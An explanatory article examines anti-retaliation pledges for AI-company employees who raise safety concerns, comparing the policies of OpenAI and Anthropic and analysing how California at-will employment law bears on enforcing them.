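# Anti-retaliation pledges for AI developer employees who raise safety concerns

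## What an anti-retaliation pledge is and why AI developers make one

An anti-retaliation pledge is a company's written promise not to punish staff for raising concerns or helping an investigation. Some of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have made such promises specifically for concerns about the safety of their models. Outsiders depend on these companies' employees for much of what they learn about dangerous systems, but employees who speak up can lose their jobs and a large part of their families' savings.

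Suppose a researcher at an AI company has tested a new model that is due to launch on Thursday. The company has a safety framework, a published set of rules for handling severe risks from its models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires certain safeguards before release if a model is good enough at, say, breaking into computer networks. The researcher thinks this model is good enough, and she knows the safeguards are unfinished. Her manager has listened to her concerns but thinks the previous model's safeguards are sufficient. She can drop the matter or email her objection to the people who decide on the launch.

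The email would create a dated record that the company knew. It would also tie her name to the claim that the company was breaking its own rules. If her manager marks her down at the next review, the email is her best evidence that he had a motive. Without it, he can say he remembers only a casual chat.

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without keeping to its own safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category of the company's Preparedness Framework. An OpenAI employee who shared the Midas Project's view would have had to weigh the possible consequences of saying so.

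### The basic terms

Retaliation is an adverse action that an employer takes against someone for raising a concern. An adverse action is a decision that harms a worker's job, pay, prospects or standing. Dismissal is the plainest example, but moving a researcher off the project she has built her career on also harms her, even if her salary stays the same. Most of the difficulty in practice is in determining the employer's reason. Managers reassign people all the time, and the same decision is retaliation or ordinary management depending on why the manager made it.

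Protected activity is the conduct that a policy or law shields from retaliation, such as reporting a problem or refusing to take part in it. In its public guidance, the New York City Bar Association counts reports inside the company as well as reports to the authorities. A company can choose to protect more conduct than the law does, so an email may be protected activity under the pledge but not under any statute.

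Good faith is a reasonable belief that the concern could be true, even if it proves mistaken. If another team had finished the safeguards without her knowledge, the researcher would be wrong but would still have acted in good faith. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) uses much the same idea of good faith and lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework among the concerns that staff may raise, so at OpenAI her email would at least be about a subject the policy covers.

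An AI developer in the US probably does not need a reason to dismiss an employee. Employment there is at will by default, which means either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. The company therefore does not have to show that the employee did the job badly. It only has to avoid a forbidden reason, or avoid being caught with one. A company may hide its real reason behind a pretext, a false stated reason for the dismissal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 allege that it did this, while OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right.

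The remaining terms concern shares, which can make up much of a researcher's pay at these companies. Vesting is the schedule on which shares granted to an employee become theirs. If a researcher's grant vests evenly over four years and the company dismisses her after two, she keeps the half that has vested and normally loses the rest. A refresh grant is a further award of shares, usually set at performance review, so a lukewarm review can cost her a great deal even if her salary stays the same. If the company is private, her vested shares do not trade on an exchange, and she may have to wait to sell them until there is a tender offer, a company-arranged sale in which holders of private shares can sell them for cash.

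### Why ordinary whistleblower protection fits badly

Whistleblower laws developed mostly to cover wrongdoing that other laws already forbid, such as fraud. The New York City Bar Association advises that a person who reports a suspected violation typically keeps protection even if the employer turns out to have broken no law. But this does much less for a person who knows that no law covers the danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the risks feared by the OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who spoke out in 2024 "weren't illegal yet".

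The gap in whistleblower protection is older than AI. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) begins with Catherine Coward, who had worked for eight years as a nurse on a psychiatric ward in Georgia. After a patient attempted suicide, the hospital's managers required statements from the staff on duty. In response, Coward told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible, and the hospital fired her. Georgia has a whistleblower statute, but her claim under it failed at summary judgment, where a judge can end a case without a trial.

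Some AI risks are even harder to fit into a legal category. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that a law protecting reports about public health might cover certain catastrophic risks, but he was less sure it would cover the risk of a model that is dangerously good at persuading people. A researcher with evidence of that risk would be reporting something new, and legislators tend to base their lists of protected subjects on past harms.

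The researcher in the opening example is now in a better position, at least if she works in California. Since January 2026 a state law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks on catastrophic risk and follow them, so breaching a framework may now also break the law. How much this helps her depends on the framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of the main developers, found that their frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. When a framework sets no number, a company can say that the model never reached the threshold, and whether the company complied becomes a matter of opinion between the researcher and her bosses.

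Few people outside the company could settle that difference. An inspector can check whether a hospital ward is understaffed by counting the nurses, but an outsider checking the researcher's claim would need the model, the test results and some knowledge of what the safeguards were supposed to do, all of which the company holds. Transformer points out that dangers may also appear while a company is using a model internally, long before the public knows that it exists. If only a dozen people have seen the results, an anonymous report may not stay anonymous for long, however secure the hotline software is.

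Money can also discourage employees from speaking up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that by his own account the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. His case doesn't represent the whole industry, and employees who joined later or sold shares earlier will have less to lose. Still, few workers in other industries have so much of their wealth controlled by an employer they might need to accuse. The employees best placed to notice a problem also often have the most to gain, on paper, if a launch goes ahead.

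### The "Right to Warn" letter

Most of the present demands come from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise. It appeared on 4 June 2024 with thirteen signatories, of whom eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one was a current Google DeepMind employee and one had formerly worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

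The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than they disclose about the abilities of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, and that they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can supervise them effectively, current and former employees are among the few who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking to anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower protection looks to illegal activity. The letter asked developers to commit to four principles:

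1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
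4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualified their request about confidential information. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but said staff should remain free to go to the public until then.

The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", given the history of such cases in the industry. The signature list shows this fear more clearly. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Only one person, at Google DeepMind, signed by name while still working for one of the companies concerned. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, called employees "an important line of safety defense" that shuts down if they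 cannot speak without retribution, TIME reported.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. It also pointed to its Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous reports that it had opened that April. Google did not comment. The hotline meets part of the letter's requests, but OpenAI's own compliance team runs it, and the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and an independent body. The two sides still disagree about confidential information, because OpenAI (2026) continues to prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures they have a legal right to make.

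The demand about criticism is still in dispute at Google DeepMind more than two years later. A non-disparagement clause is a contract term forbidding criticism of the company, and in October 2026 some of the laboratory's British staff found that theirs lasts for life. They checked their contracts after a departing engineer, Sofia Liguori, told the BBC about hers, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google has dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes one employee who doubted that the clause was enforceable at all and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". An employee deciding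 whether to send a risky email will give the contract more weight than an executive's assurance.

### What the companies get out of it

AI developers have their own reasons to promise protection. Senior managers cannot fix problems that employees are afraid to mention, and a researcher who trusts the internal channel has less reason to go to a reporter. AIWI identified sixteen cases in about a year, up to early 2026, in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Nobody knows how many of those insiders would have kept their concerns internal if they had trusted their employer. A journalist with long experience of whistleblowers writes in Transformer that almost all of them had first tried an official channel and failed. He has met only those who gave up on official channels, so this says little about how often such channels work.

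Executives also worry that a generous pledge will lead staff to release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, or turn every disagreement about a launch into a formal complaint. But a pledge is good publicity. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, a few months after a public row over its non-disclosure agreements. Transformer questioned how much of it was public relations, while OpenAI said that it had long had the policy. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI and has lobbied companies to publish their policies, welcomed Anthropic's decision to act without a scandal or direct pressure from a regulator. That is fair, but SB 53, which adds whistleblower protections and which Anthropic had supported, was only weeks from taking effect.

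Both companies have since revised their published policies, OpenAI in January 2026 and Anthropic in March. AIWI noted that Anthropic's first public version covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and left other misconduct to unreleased policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found only fragments of Google DeepMind's and Meta's policies in public, mostly in the parent company's general code of conduct.

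The researcher with the unsent email may well have a pledge to read, depending on where she works. She would want to know exactly what the company has promised, whether the promise covers her email, and who could enforce it, since the company wrote the promise and would also be the one to break it. Even if the company did everything it promised, she might lose shares, projects or a promotion. And if her career suffered six months later, she would need some way to tell whether the email was the cause.

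## How to read the written promise

The promise itself is usually one sentence. OpenAI prohibits retaliation "against anyone who raises concerns in good faith". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the promise takes six words: "we will protect reporters from retaliation". An employee who stops reading there knows very little, because the definitions and procedures elsewhere determine how far she can rely on it. She can get at most of them by asking six questions:

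1. Who does the promise cover?
2. Which concerns does it cover?
3. To whom may she voice them?
4. What counts as retaliation?
5. Who hears a complaint of retaliation?
6. What does the victim receive if the company agrees that someone retaliated?

The promise applies to an employee only if it covers her and her concern, and she raises that concern with someone on the company's list. The remaining questions are about how much the promise helps her if a manager breaks it.

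An employee should also read the verbs closely, because "will" commits the company to act and "may" does not. She should keep a dated copy of the policy too. Anthropic has issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since February 2026, and the wording that matters to her is probably what it said on the day she raised her concern.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's policy of 12 January 2026 is thirteen pages long, up from three in the October 2024 version. OpenAI did not list the changes when it announced the revision, and the published copy has no revision history, although its contents page lists one. Readers have to compare the two versions to find out what changed.

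OpenAI's policy covers nearly everyone who works there now, including employees, agents, interns, anyone else who provides services to the company, and its extended workforce, meaning people who work there through another employer. In the footnotes, OpenAI asks contractors to take a concern to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency, and warns that their employer's code may apply instead of OpenAI's. OpenAI can promise that its managers will not punish a contractor, but it's much less clear what it would do if the contractor's agency did.

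OpenAI prohibits retaliation against "anyone" who raises a concern, which would include former employees, but its general definition of retaliation covers only adverse action against "you", meaning its present personnel. An appendix on individual countries extends the protections to former employees, job applicants, shareholders and others where European Union whistleblower law requires it, so a former employee in Dublin may have a promise that her former colleague in San Francisco lacks. The appendix does not cover the United Kingdom. OpenAI's general explanation for leaving out a country is that local law adds nothing or does not apply to the company.

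#### Misconduct and AI safety concerns

The biggest change is in which concerns OpenAI covers. In 2024 OpenAI listed AI safety among the subjects staff might raise, but only where they involved a violation of law, regulation or company policy. It treated objections to a product launch as concerns about "business or policy decisions" and referred them to the team in charge of the subject. The email from the researcher with the unfinished safeguards might have gone to the people who had planned Thursday's launch. The ban on retaliation covered anyone who raised "a concern", so it probably would have protected her even then, but only through that general wording.

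OpenAI now has a separate category for AI safety concerns. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include gaps in testing, insufficient safeguards against known misuse and new risks from a model's capabilities. The category helps staff because the dangers that worry them most are often ones that no law prohibits yet.

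The other category is misconduct, which has a very different procedure. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks the prospective investigators for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a policy. It gives the person who made the report an update within 30 days, except in unusual circumstances.

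OpenAI's Compliance team reviews AI safety concerns together with experts on the subject. They check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or they can conclude that the decision already had "appropriate stakeholder involvement" and stop there. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline. Even if the employee is right about the danger, the review could close, correctly by its own standard, with the model still on sale.

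There are sensible reasons to handle safety concerns this way. A compliance officer cannot judge whether a model's safeguards will hold, and a formal investigation suggests wrongdoing, which could turn an ordinary technical argument into a disciplinary matter. Researchers might raise fewer doubts if each one put a colleague under investigation. But these reasons don't explain why safety concerns have no deadline, even though a launch date makes them more urgent than most expenses cases.

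The word "intentional" determines whether some reports are classed as misconduct or as safety concerns. At OpenAI in 2024, any violation of company policy on safe AI development counted as misconduct. In 2026, a breach of the company's AI policies is misconduct only if it is intentional, while a breach of law or regulation is misconduct even if unintentional. If a team honestly misreads the Preparedness Framework, that is therefore a safety concern, but under SB 53 the same mistake may also break the law and so count as misconduct. A researcher who reasonably suspects a breach of the law would do well to say so in the email reporting it, because that could lead to an investigation.

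OpenAI protects employees who raise concerns, help a colleague raise one, take part in an investigation or refuse "to participate in misconduct". The protections for helping a colleague and for refusing are new since 2024. The protection for refusal does not extend to safety concerns. If an employee refuses to work on a release because she believes it is dangerous, but cannot say that it breaks a law or deliberately breaks a policy, she is protected for raising the concern, but her manager can decide how to respond to her refusal.

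#### The good-faith test

In 2024, OpenAI promised protection "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated", but did not define good faith. It has since removed that phrase and instead asks for a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred, or that an AI safety concern "needs to be further addressed".

The reasonable-belief test is generous for misconduct, since a person can reasonably believe that something may have happened and be wrong. It is trickier for safety concerns. Suppose a researcher's manager replies that the launch committee has already considered her point. She may still think the risk is too high, but OpenAI could answer that the point needed no further attention. OpenAI also asks staff in the policy to accept that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. Her safest course is to write down what the committee had not seen, or had seen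 but not answered.

OpenAI defines bad faith as raising a concern that one knows to be false or misleading. An employee who honestly holds an unreasonable belief meets neither this definition nor the test for good faith, and OpenAI has not committed itself to protecting her. Few cases will depend on this gap, because a company that wants to punish someone will usually find it easier to cite her performance than to argue that her beliefs were unreasonable.

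#### Regulators, journalists and documents

OpenAI's pledge now covers reports to the authorities much better than before. In 2024 the company said that it did not prohibit staff from going to government agencies. It now says that staff are always free to do so, that they need not tell the company in advance, and that it protects them from retaliation if they act in good faith. The added promise is useful because an employer could allow a report and still retaliate later. OpenAI also names Congress and the California Attorney General, whose hotline takes reports about breaches of SB 53 and potentially catastrophic safety issues.

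The list does not include journalists, campaign groups or outside safety evaluators. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. The exceptions are in the European appendix. Staff there may have protection for going public if they have already reported and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent or manifest danger, that an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may destroy the evidence. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter wanted similar protection for everyone.

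An employee who wants to report also needs evidence, and the 2026 text could be more helpful on this point. In 2024 OpenAI told staff that it did not prohibit them from providing "documents or other information" to agencies. The 2026 text omits the reference to documents. It lists taking OpenAI's documents outside its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law", and lists moving internal information out and setting up alternative communication channels as security violations. The legal exception may cover a researcher who sends test results to the Attorney General. It is less likely to cover one who first forwards them to her private email for possible later use. She would be wise to see a lawyer before she copies anything.

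In 2024, OpenAI prohibited its personnel from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report through its hotline, the Integrity Line. The main text no longer includes that rule. It now says that OpenAI cannot access the technical data that would identify the reporter and will respect requests for anonymity. But a manager could still try to guess who made the report from the short list of people who saw the results, which the old rule would have prohibited. In the European Union, OpenAI still promises not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without her consent, unless the law requires it, but that is not quite a ban on trying to guess who she is.

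In another respect, staff have more freedom than before. In the 2024 version, OpenAI asked them not to conduct their own review or investigation. It has since removed that request, so a researcher who checks whether the safeguards really are unfinished is no longer going against the company's wishes.

#### What happens when someone retaliates

The 2024 version banned retaliation without defining it. The 2026 version defines it as any adverse action taken against someone because she used her rights under the policy, or meant to discourage her or others from raising concerns. Moving a researcher to a dull project as a warning to the rest of the team would count as retaliation, even if she had never filed a report.

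OpenAI gives examples: an attempt to dismiss someone, a demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment, and "a pattern of intentionally isolating you". A single exclusion might count too, but the words "pattern" and "intentionally" will make it easier for a manager to excuse one as isolated or accidental. The examples don't mention shares or refresh grants, though "any adverse action" is broad enough to include them. OpenAI then excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which narrows the protection considerably.

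Retaliation is itself a kind of misconduct, so a researcher's complaint that her boss punished her for calling the model dangerous gets a formal investigation, while her original warning gets a review with no deadline. One of the company's own teams investigates, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, often with HR. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI does not state which manager that is. If that manager also approved the launch, the earlier check on the investigators for conflicts of interest won't help her much. The company may notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

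OpenAI has also added that it may contact the person who complained 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, to see whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation. This is a good idea, but the commitment is weak. The follow-up is optional, covers only certain types of complaint, and appears only in the misconduct procedure. A person who raised only a safety concern can report retaliation, but she has no scheduled call to expect. OpenAI would be most likely to check on her after she had already complained of retaliation, and an earlier check would help more. The interval is also short, since a poor review or a small refresh grant could arrive long after day 45.

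The policy sets out discipline for the person who retaliated but no specific remedy for the person who suffered it. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that staff who retaliate "will be subject to discipline". In 2026 it writes that retaliation "may result in discipline", up to dismissal. Neither version offers the victim her job back, lost pay, the shares that would have vested or her old project. In 2024 OpenAI did write that it would take remedial action as appropriate on any concern, but the 2026 version omits this. OpenAI could still choose to remedy the harm, and perhaps it would. But it could also dismiss the manager who got a researcher fired and leave her without a job.

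### Anthropic's RSP reporting policy

Anthropic has spread its promise over several documents. The RSP contains a short promise to protect reporters and outlines a reporting process. The RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy has the details. Anthropic published that policy in December 2025, revised it internally in February 2026 and posted the revision on 24 March, so for some weeks outsiders were reading a version that staff no longer used. Anthropic (2026) also summarises its reporting channels on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments.

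AIWI noted that Anthropic wrote the December version of its reporting process for employees and Board members, but that research partners and organisations that evaluate its models also seemed able to use it. Anthropic can't demote an outside evaluator, but it could stop inviting one back, and a promise designed for employees may not cover that.

#### A promise tied to one framework

Anthropic has tied its published pledge to the RSP, so an employee has to read the framework to learn which concerns the pledge covers. The researcher from the opening example would run into trouble because her concern is a model that is too good at breaking into computer networks. According to Anthropic, the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research in key domains. Cyber offence falls under another document, the Frontier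 Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulation.

If she worked at Anthropic, her email might not report noncompliance with the RSP, so the pledge might not cover it. The published promise covers breaches of the framework Anthropic adopted voluntarily, but does not clearly cover breaches of the one it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic may well protect such reports under an internal policy, and state law may protect her regardless. But Anthropic had not published its policies for other misconduct by December 2025, so outsiders could not check whether they covered reports like hers.

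The RSP has also become harder to breach. In the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. It calls the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan of safety work, "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so an employee who sees the company miss one may have no violation to report. Some firm commitments remain, including regular risk reports and safeguards at least as strong as the present ones against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. But a pledge to protect reports of noncompliance covers less whenever the company turns a commitment into a goal. OpenAI's category of safety concerns does not have this problem, because it does not depend on a breach.

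Anthropic also relies on its employees to object if the public version of a risk report leaves out too much, and it shares the unredacted version of each report with at least 200 of them. Until July 2026 the RSP required it to share the full report with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. Only a handful of the employees who get the full report may know enough to spot a particular omission, and a manager could probably name that handful.

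#### Reports, conversations and the law

Staff can choose who receives a report of noncompliance. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. This choice matters because the officer also approves model development and deployment decisions and interprets the RSP. Someone who thinks a launch broke the rules might otherwise have to report it to the person who approved it. When a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a Board member. An employee should ask before filing whether approving a launch that broke the rules counts as "conduct".

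Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting any problems it finds and keeping a record. It updates the Board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the Board promptly, and it may tell the public. Anthropic sets no deadlines in days, but its commitments to investigate and report to the Board are firmer than what OpenAI offers for a safety concern.

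In February Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally about a possible violation. Most people would rather ask a question than file a report, and one good answer must settle many worries. Under Anthropic's policy, however, an informal conversation is not a "report". The duty to investigate applies only to reports, and the six-word promise applies only to people who make them. An employee who asks a few awkward questions and is taken off the project a week later may find that the promise doesn't cover her. Anthropic has some reason for the rule, since it can't send every informal conversation to the Board, but it could have protected these conversations without investigating them. Until it does, an employee whose question has not gone well should put it in writing through the formal channel the same day.

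A bigger problem is that the policy begins by defining protected activity as action "protected by law". Read literally, this makes the pledge a promise to obey the law, which Anthropic has to do anyway. It would add nothing for the employees who need it most, those whose concerns no statute covers. The RSP supports a broader reading, because its promise to protect reporters has no such limit, and both documents are plainly meant to protect people who report noncompliance. In a dispute, an employee would cite the RSP, but the company's lawyers could cite the definition. Anthropic could resolve this by deleting "protected by law" from the definition.

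Separately from its reporting policy, Anthropic promises in the RSP not to use non-disparagement clauses to keep current, former or prospective staff from voicing safety concerns publicly. If it does offer an agreement with such a clause, the clause will not stop them from raising those concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The general part of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers neither former staff nor public statements. Anthropic's promise is about contract terms, though, so it would not stop a manager from resenting an employee for giving an interview.

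#### Complaints and exceptions

Anthropic's policy lists subtle forms of retaliation, so an employee doesn't have to argue that something short of dismissal can count. The list also warns managers who might not think of a cold shoulder as punishment.

Her complaint, however, goes to a manager or a People Partner, the HR contact for her part of the company. So at Anthropic a safety report can reach an executive or a Board member, but a retaliation complaint starts with the people nearest to the employee. OpenAI, by contrast, reviews safety concerns informally and investigates retaliation complaints formally. Anthropic's process works for a complaint about one rude colleague but badly for one about the manager, because the only other choice is an HR partner who may work with that manager every day. The quarterly updates to the Board cover reports of noncompliance with the RSP. If reports went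 up and the people who made them kept leaving, the updates alone might not alert the Board to the pattern.

The policy also has an exceptions clause. An employee who finds such a clause in a pledge should check who can grant exceptions and when. If an executive can grant one after a complaint is made, the executive could use it to excuse the retaliation the pledge forbids. An exception that the Board must approve in writing beforehand would do much less harm.

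The RSP sets out no remedy for a victim of retaliation. Under the policy, Anthropic does commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it has kept the main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check that the reporting channel exists and that the Board received its updates. But the review excludes substantive outcomes, so it probably wouldn't establish whether a particular researcher lost her project because of an email she wrote.

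On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and a line for possible violations of its RSP commitments. It adds that confidentiality protections let employees raise concerns "without fear of retaliation". That is wider than the promise in the RSP, but it is a public description with no rule that a manager could break. Anthropic describes only the line for RSP violations as anonymous, so the researcher with a worry about hacking might have to raise it in the general forum under her own name.

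### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to read in this way because, in 2025, the Future of Life Institute found only fragments of their policies in public. Either company may have published more since. Most of the fragments were in general codes of conduct, which can firmly forbid retaliation and still leave most of the six questions open. For instance, an engineer would need to know whether the code protects someone who objects to a launch that breaks no rule, and a code for a whole advertising or social media business was probably not written with her in mind.

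### The answers for OpenAI and Anthropic

The answers for Anthropic combine the RSP of July 2026 with the reporting policy as revised in February.

| Question | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it cover? | Employees, agents, interns, contractors and other service providers; former staff where EU law requires it | Staff; outside partners and evaluators also seem able to use the channel |
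| Which concerns? | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Possible noncompliance with the RSP |
| Voiced to whom? | Managers, Compliance, the hotline and other internal teams; public authorities without notice | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a Board member if the report concerns the officer |
| What counts as retaliation? | Adverse action because of a concern, or meant to deter one; not "honest feedback or performance management" | A list that includes subtle forms, but with protected activity defined as action "protected by law" |
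| Who hears the complaint? | An internal investigation team, which agrees the outcome with a manager | A manager or People Partner |
| What does the victim receive? | No stated remedy; the retaliator may face discipline | No stated remedy in the RSP |

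## Whether the promise binds an employer that can dismiss at will

An American AI company's offer letter, which the employee signs, usually lets the company dismiss her at any time, with or without cause. The company usually also has a policy, which she may never have signed, that promises not to punish her for raising concerns. If it dismisses her for raising one, it breaks the policy but acts within the terms of the letter. A California court will start from the letter, and she will have to persuade it that the policy is also part of her contract. That is possible but difficult, and she may not win much money.

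Suppose a researcher works for a California developer whose safety framework commits it to testing, before release, how well each new model can persuade people. Her team skips the test to meet a launch date. She emails the head of safety to report the breach, and three weeks later the company eliminates her job. Assume that no statute requires the test, because the risk falls outside SB 53, and that she can prove the email was the reason she lost her job. Proving this may be the hardest part in practice, but even with proof she needs a legal claim.

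### What "at will" allows

In California the at-will default comes from section 2922 of the Labor Code, which applies to any job without a fixed term. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the leading modern decision on the rule, the California Supreme Court held that an at-will employer may act "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently", without warnings or fair procedures. The researcher therefore gains nothing by showing that the company treated her unfairly.

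But section 2922 only creates a presumption, which the two sides can override by agreement. They can agree that the company will dismiss only for good cause, meaning a fair and honest reason connected with the business. They can also agree to limit dismissal only in some situations, as a promise not to retaliate does. Under such a promise, the company can still dismiss the researcher for poor work, to save money or for no reason at all, but not for sending the email.

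### When a policy becomes part of the contract

An employee can prove such an agreement without a signed document. Courts recognise implied contracts, which they infer from how the two sides behaved, including what the employer wrote in its personnel policies.

The California Supreme Court's *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988) concerned an internal report much like the researcher's. Daniel Foley managed the company's Los Angeles branch and had nearly seven years of promotions and good reviews. In January 1983 he privately told a vice-president that his new supervisor was under FBI investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. The vice-president told him to forget what he had heard. In March the company paid Foley a merit bonus, then forced him out two days later after telling him his performance was poor. Foley alleged these facts, and the judges had to assume they were true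 because the case had not reached trial.

Foley also alleged that managers had repeatedly assured him his job was safe, and that the company's written "Termination Guidelines" set out seven steps to follow before any dismissal. The court let him sue for breach of an implied contract because a jury could find that he had reasonably relied on the guidelines and the assurances, even though nobody had signed a promise to keep him.

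Guz had a harder case because his employer had disclaimed any such promise. Bechtel, an engineering company, laid him off after 22 years when it closed his unit. Its policy said that employees had no agreements guaranteeing continuous service. The court said a handbook disclaimer is evidence a judge must weigh, but does not settle the matter. Bechtel had also given staff detailed rules about dismissals, and a jury could find that those rules bound it. The judges thought this possible even for layoff "Guidelines" that went mainly to supervisors, because they were long and formal and employees knew about them. By that standard, a jury could well find that a policy like OpenAI's, which runs thirteen pages and includes definitions and deadlines, binds the company.

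The court then held Bechtel only to what it had written. Bechtel's rules covered how it would dismiss individuals and choose people for layoff, but did not limit its freedom to close a whole unit, so Guz lost his main argument. The court sent back to the lower court his claim that Bechtel had not followed its own layoff procedures, but noted that even the right remedy for breaking a procedural promise was a difficult question. An employee whose company promised her an update within 30 days and never sent one would face the same question.

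The researcher's position is better than Guz's in one way, because the promise she relies on covers exactly what happened to her, so she does not need to prove a general right to keep her job.

#### The signed letter and the disclaimer

An employee's signed at-will offer letter is a bigger obstacle than the handbook was in *Guz v. Bechtel*. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide to California employment law, cites a footnote in *Guz* listing cases where courts held that an employee who has signed an express at-will agreement cannot overcome it by proving a contrary implied understanding. In the California Supreme Court's *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, the dismissed employee accepted this rule and argued only that his letter was unclear.

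The employee could reply that her claim does not contradict her at-will letter. The employees in *Guz* and *Dore* claimed they could be dismissed only for good cause, which is incompatible with a clear at-will term. She wants the company to keep a written promise not to dismiss her for one particular reason. The company will answer that "for any reason" includes that one. Neither *Foley* nor *Guz* settles the argument, because neither employee had both signed an at-will letter and received a written promise against dismissal for a particular reason.

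Her second reply is that the rule Dore accepted covers only implied agreements made before the signed contract or at the same time. If the company adopted its pledge after she joined, she can argue that it changed the terms and that she accepted the change by continuing to work. The company may then point to another common sentence in offer letters, under which only a document signed by a senior officer can change at-will status. She should check her letter for that sentence before she relies on the pledge.

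The company may also have put a disclaimer in its staff handbook or in the policy itself. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and employment contracts do not disclaim them. AIWI found no language in OpenAI's revised policy that would make its promise enforceable beyond what statutes already require, and found that OpenAI does not tell staff the promise may be voluntary. The warning is sound, but AIWI's rule is a little stricter than *Guz*, which leaves room for implied promises. Seyfarth also describes a 2008 case in which the Salvation Army failed to overturn a judgment for a former employee, although several of its handbooks said employment was at will.

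#### The right to change the policy

Companies usually reserve the right to amend their policies, and California law largely lets them do so even when they haven't. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the state's Supreme Court allowed a telephone company to withdraw its promise of job security to managers because the policy had run for a reasonable time, the company had given reasonable notice, and it had not taken away vested benefits.

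An AI developer could probably withdraw its pledge in the same way for future reports. It would have much more trouble withdrawing the pledge the day after a report in order to dismiss the person who made it. The difficult cases are in between, such as a company that narrows its definition of retaliation while an investigation is open. The employee would argue that the old wording covered her report, and she would need to have kept a copy of that wording.

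#### What a broken contract is worth

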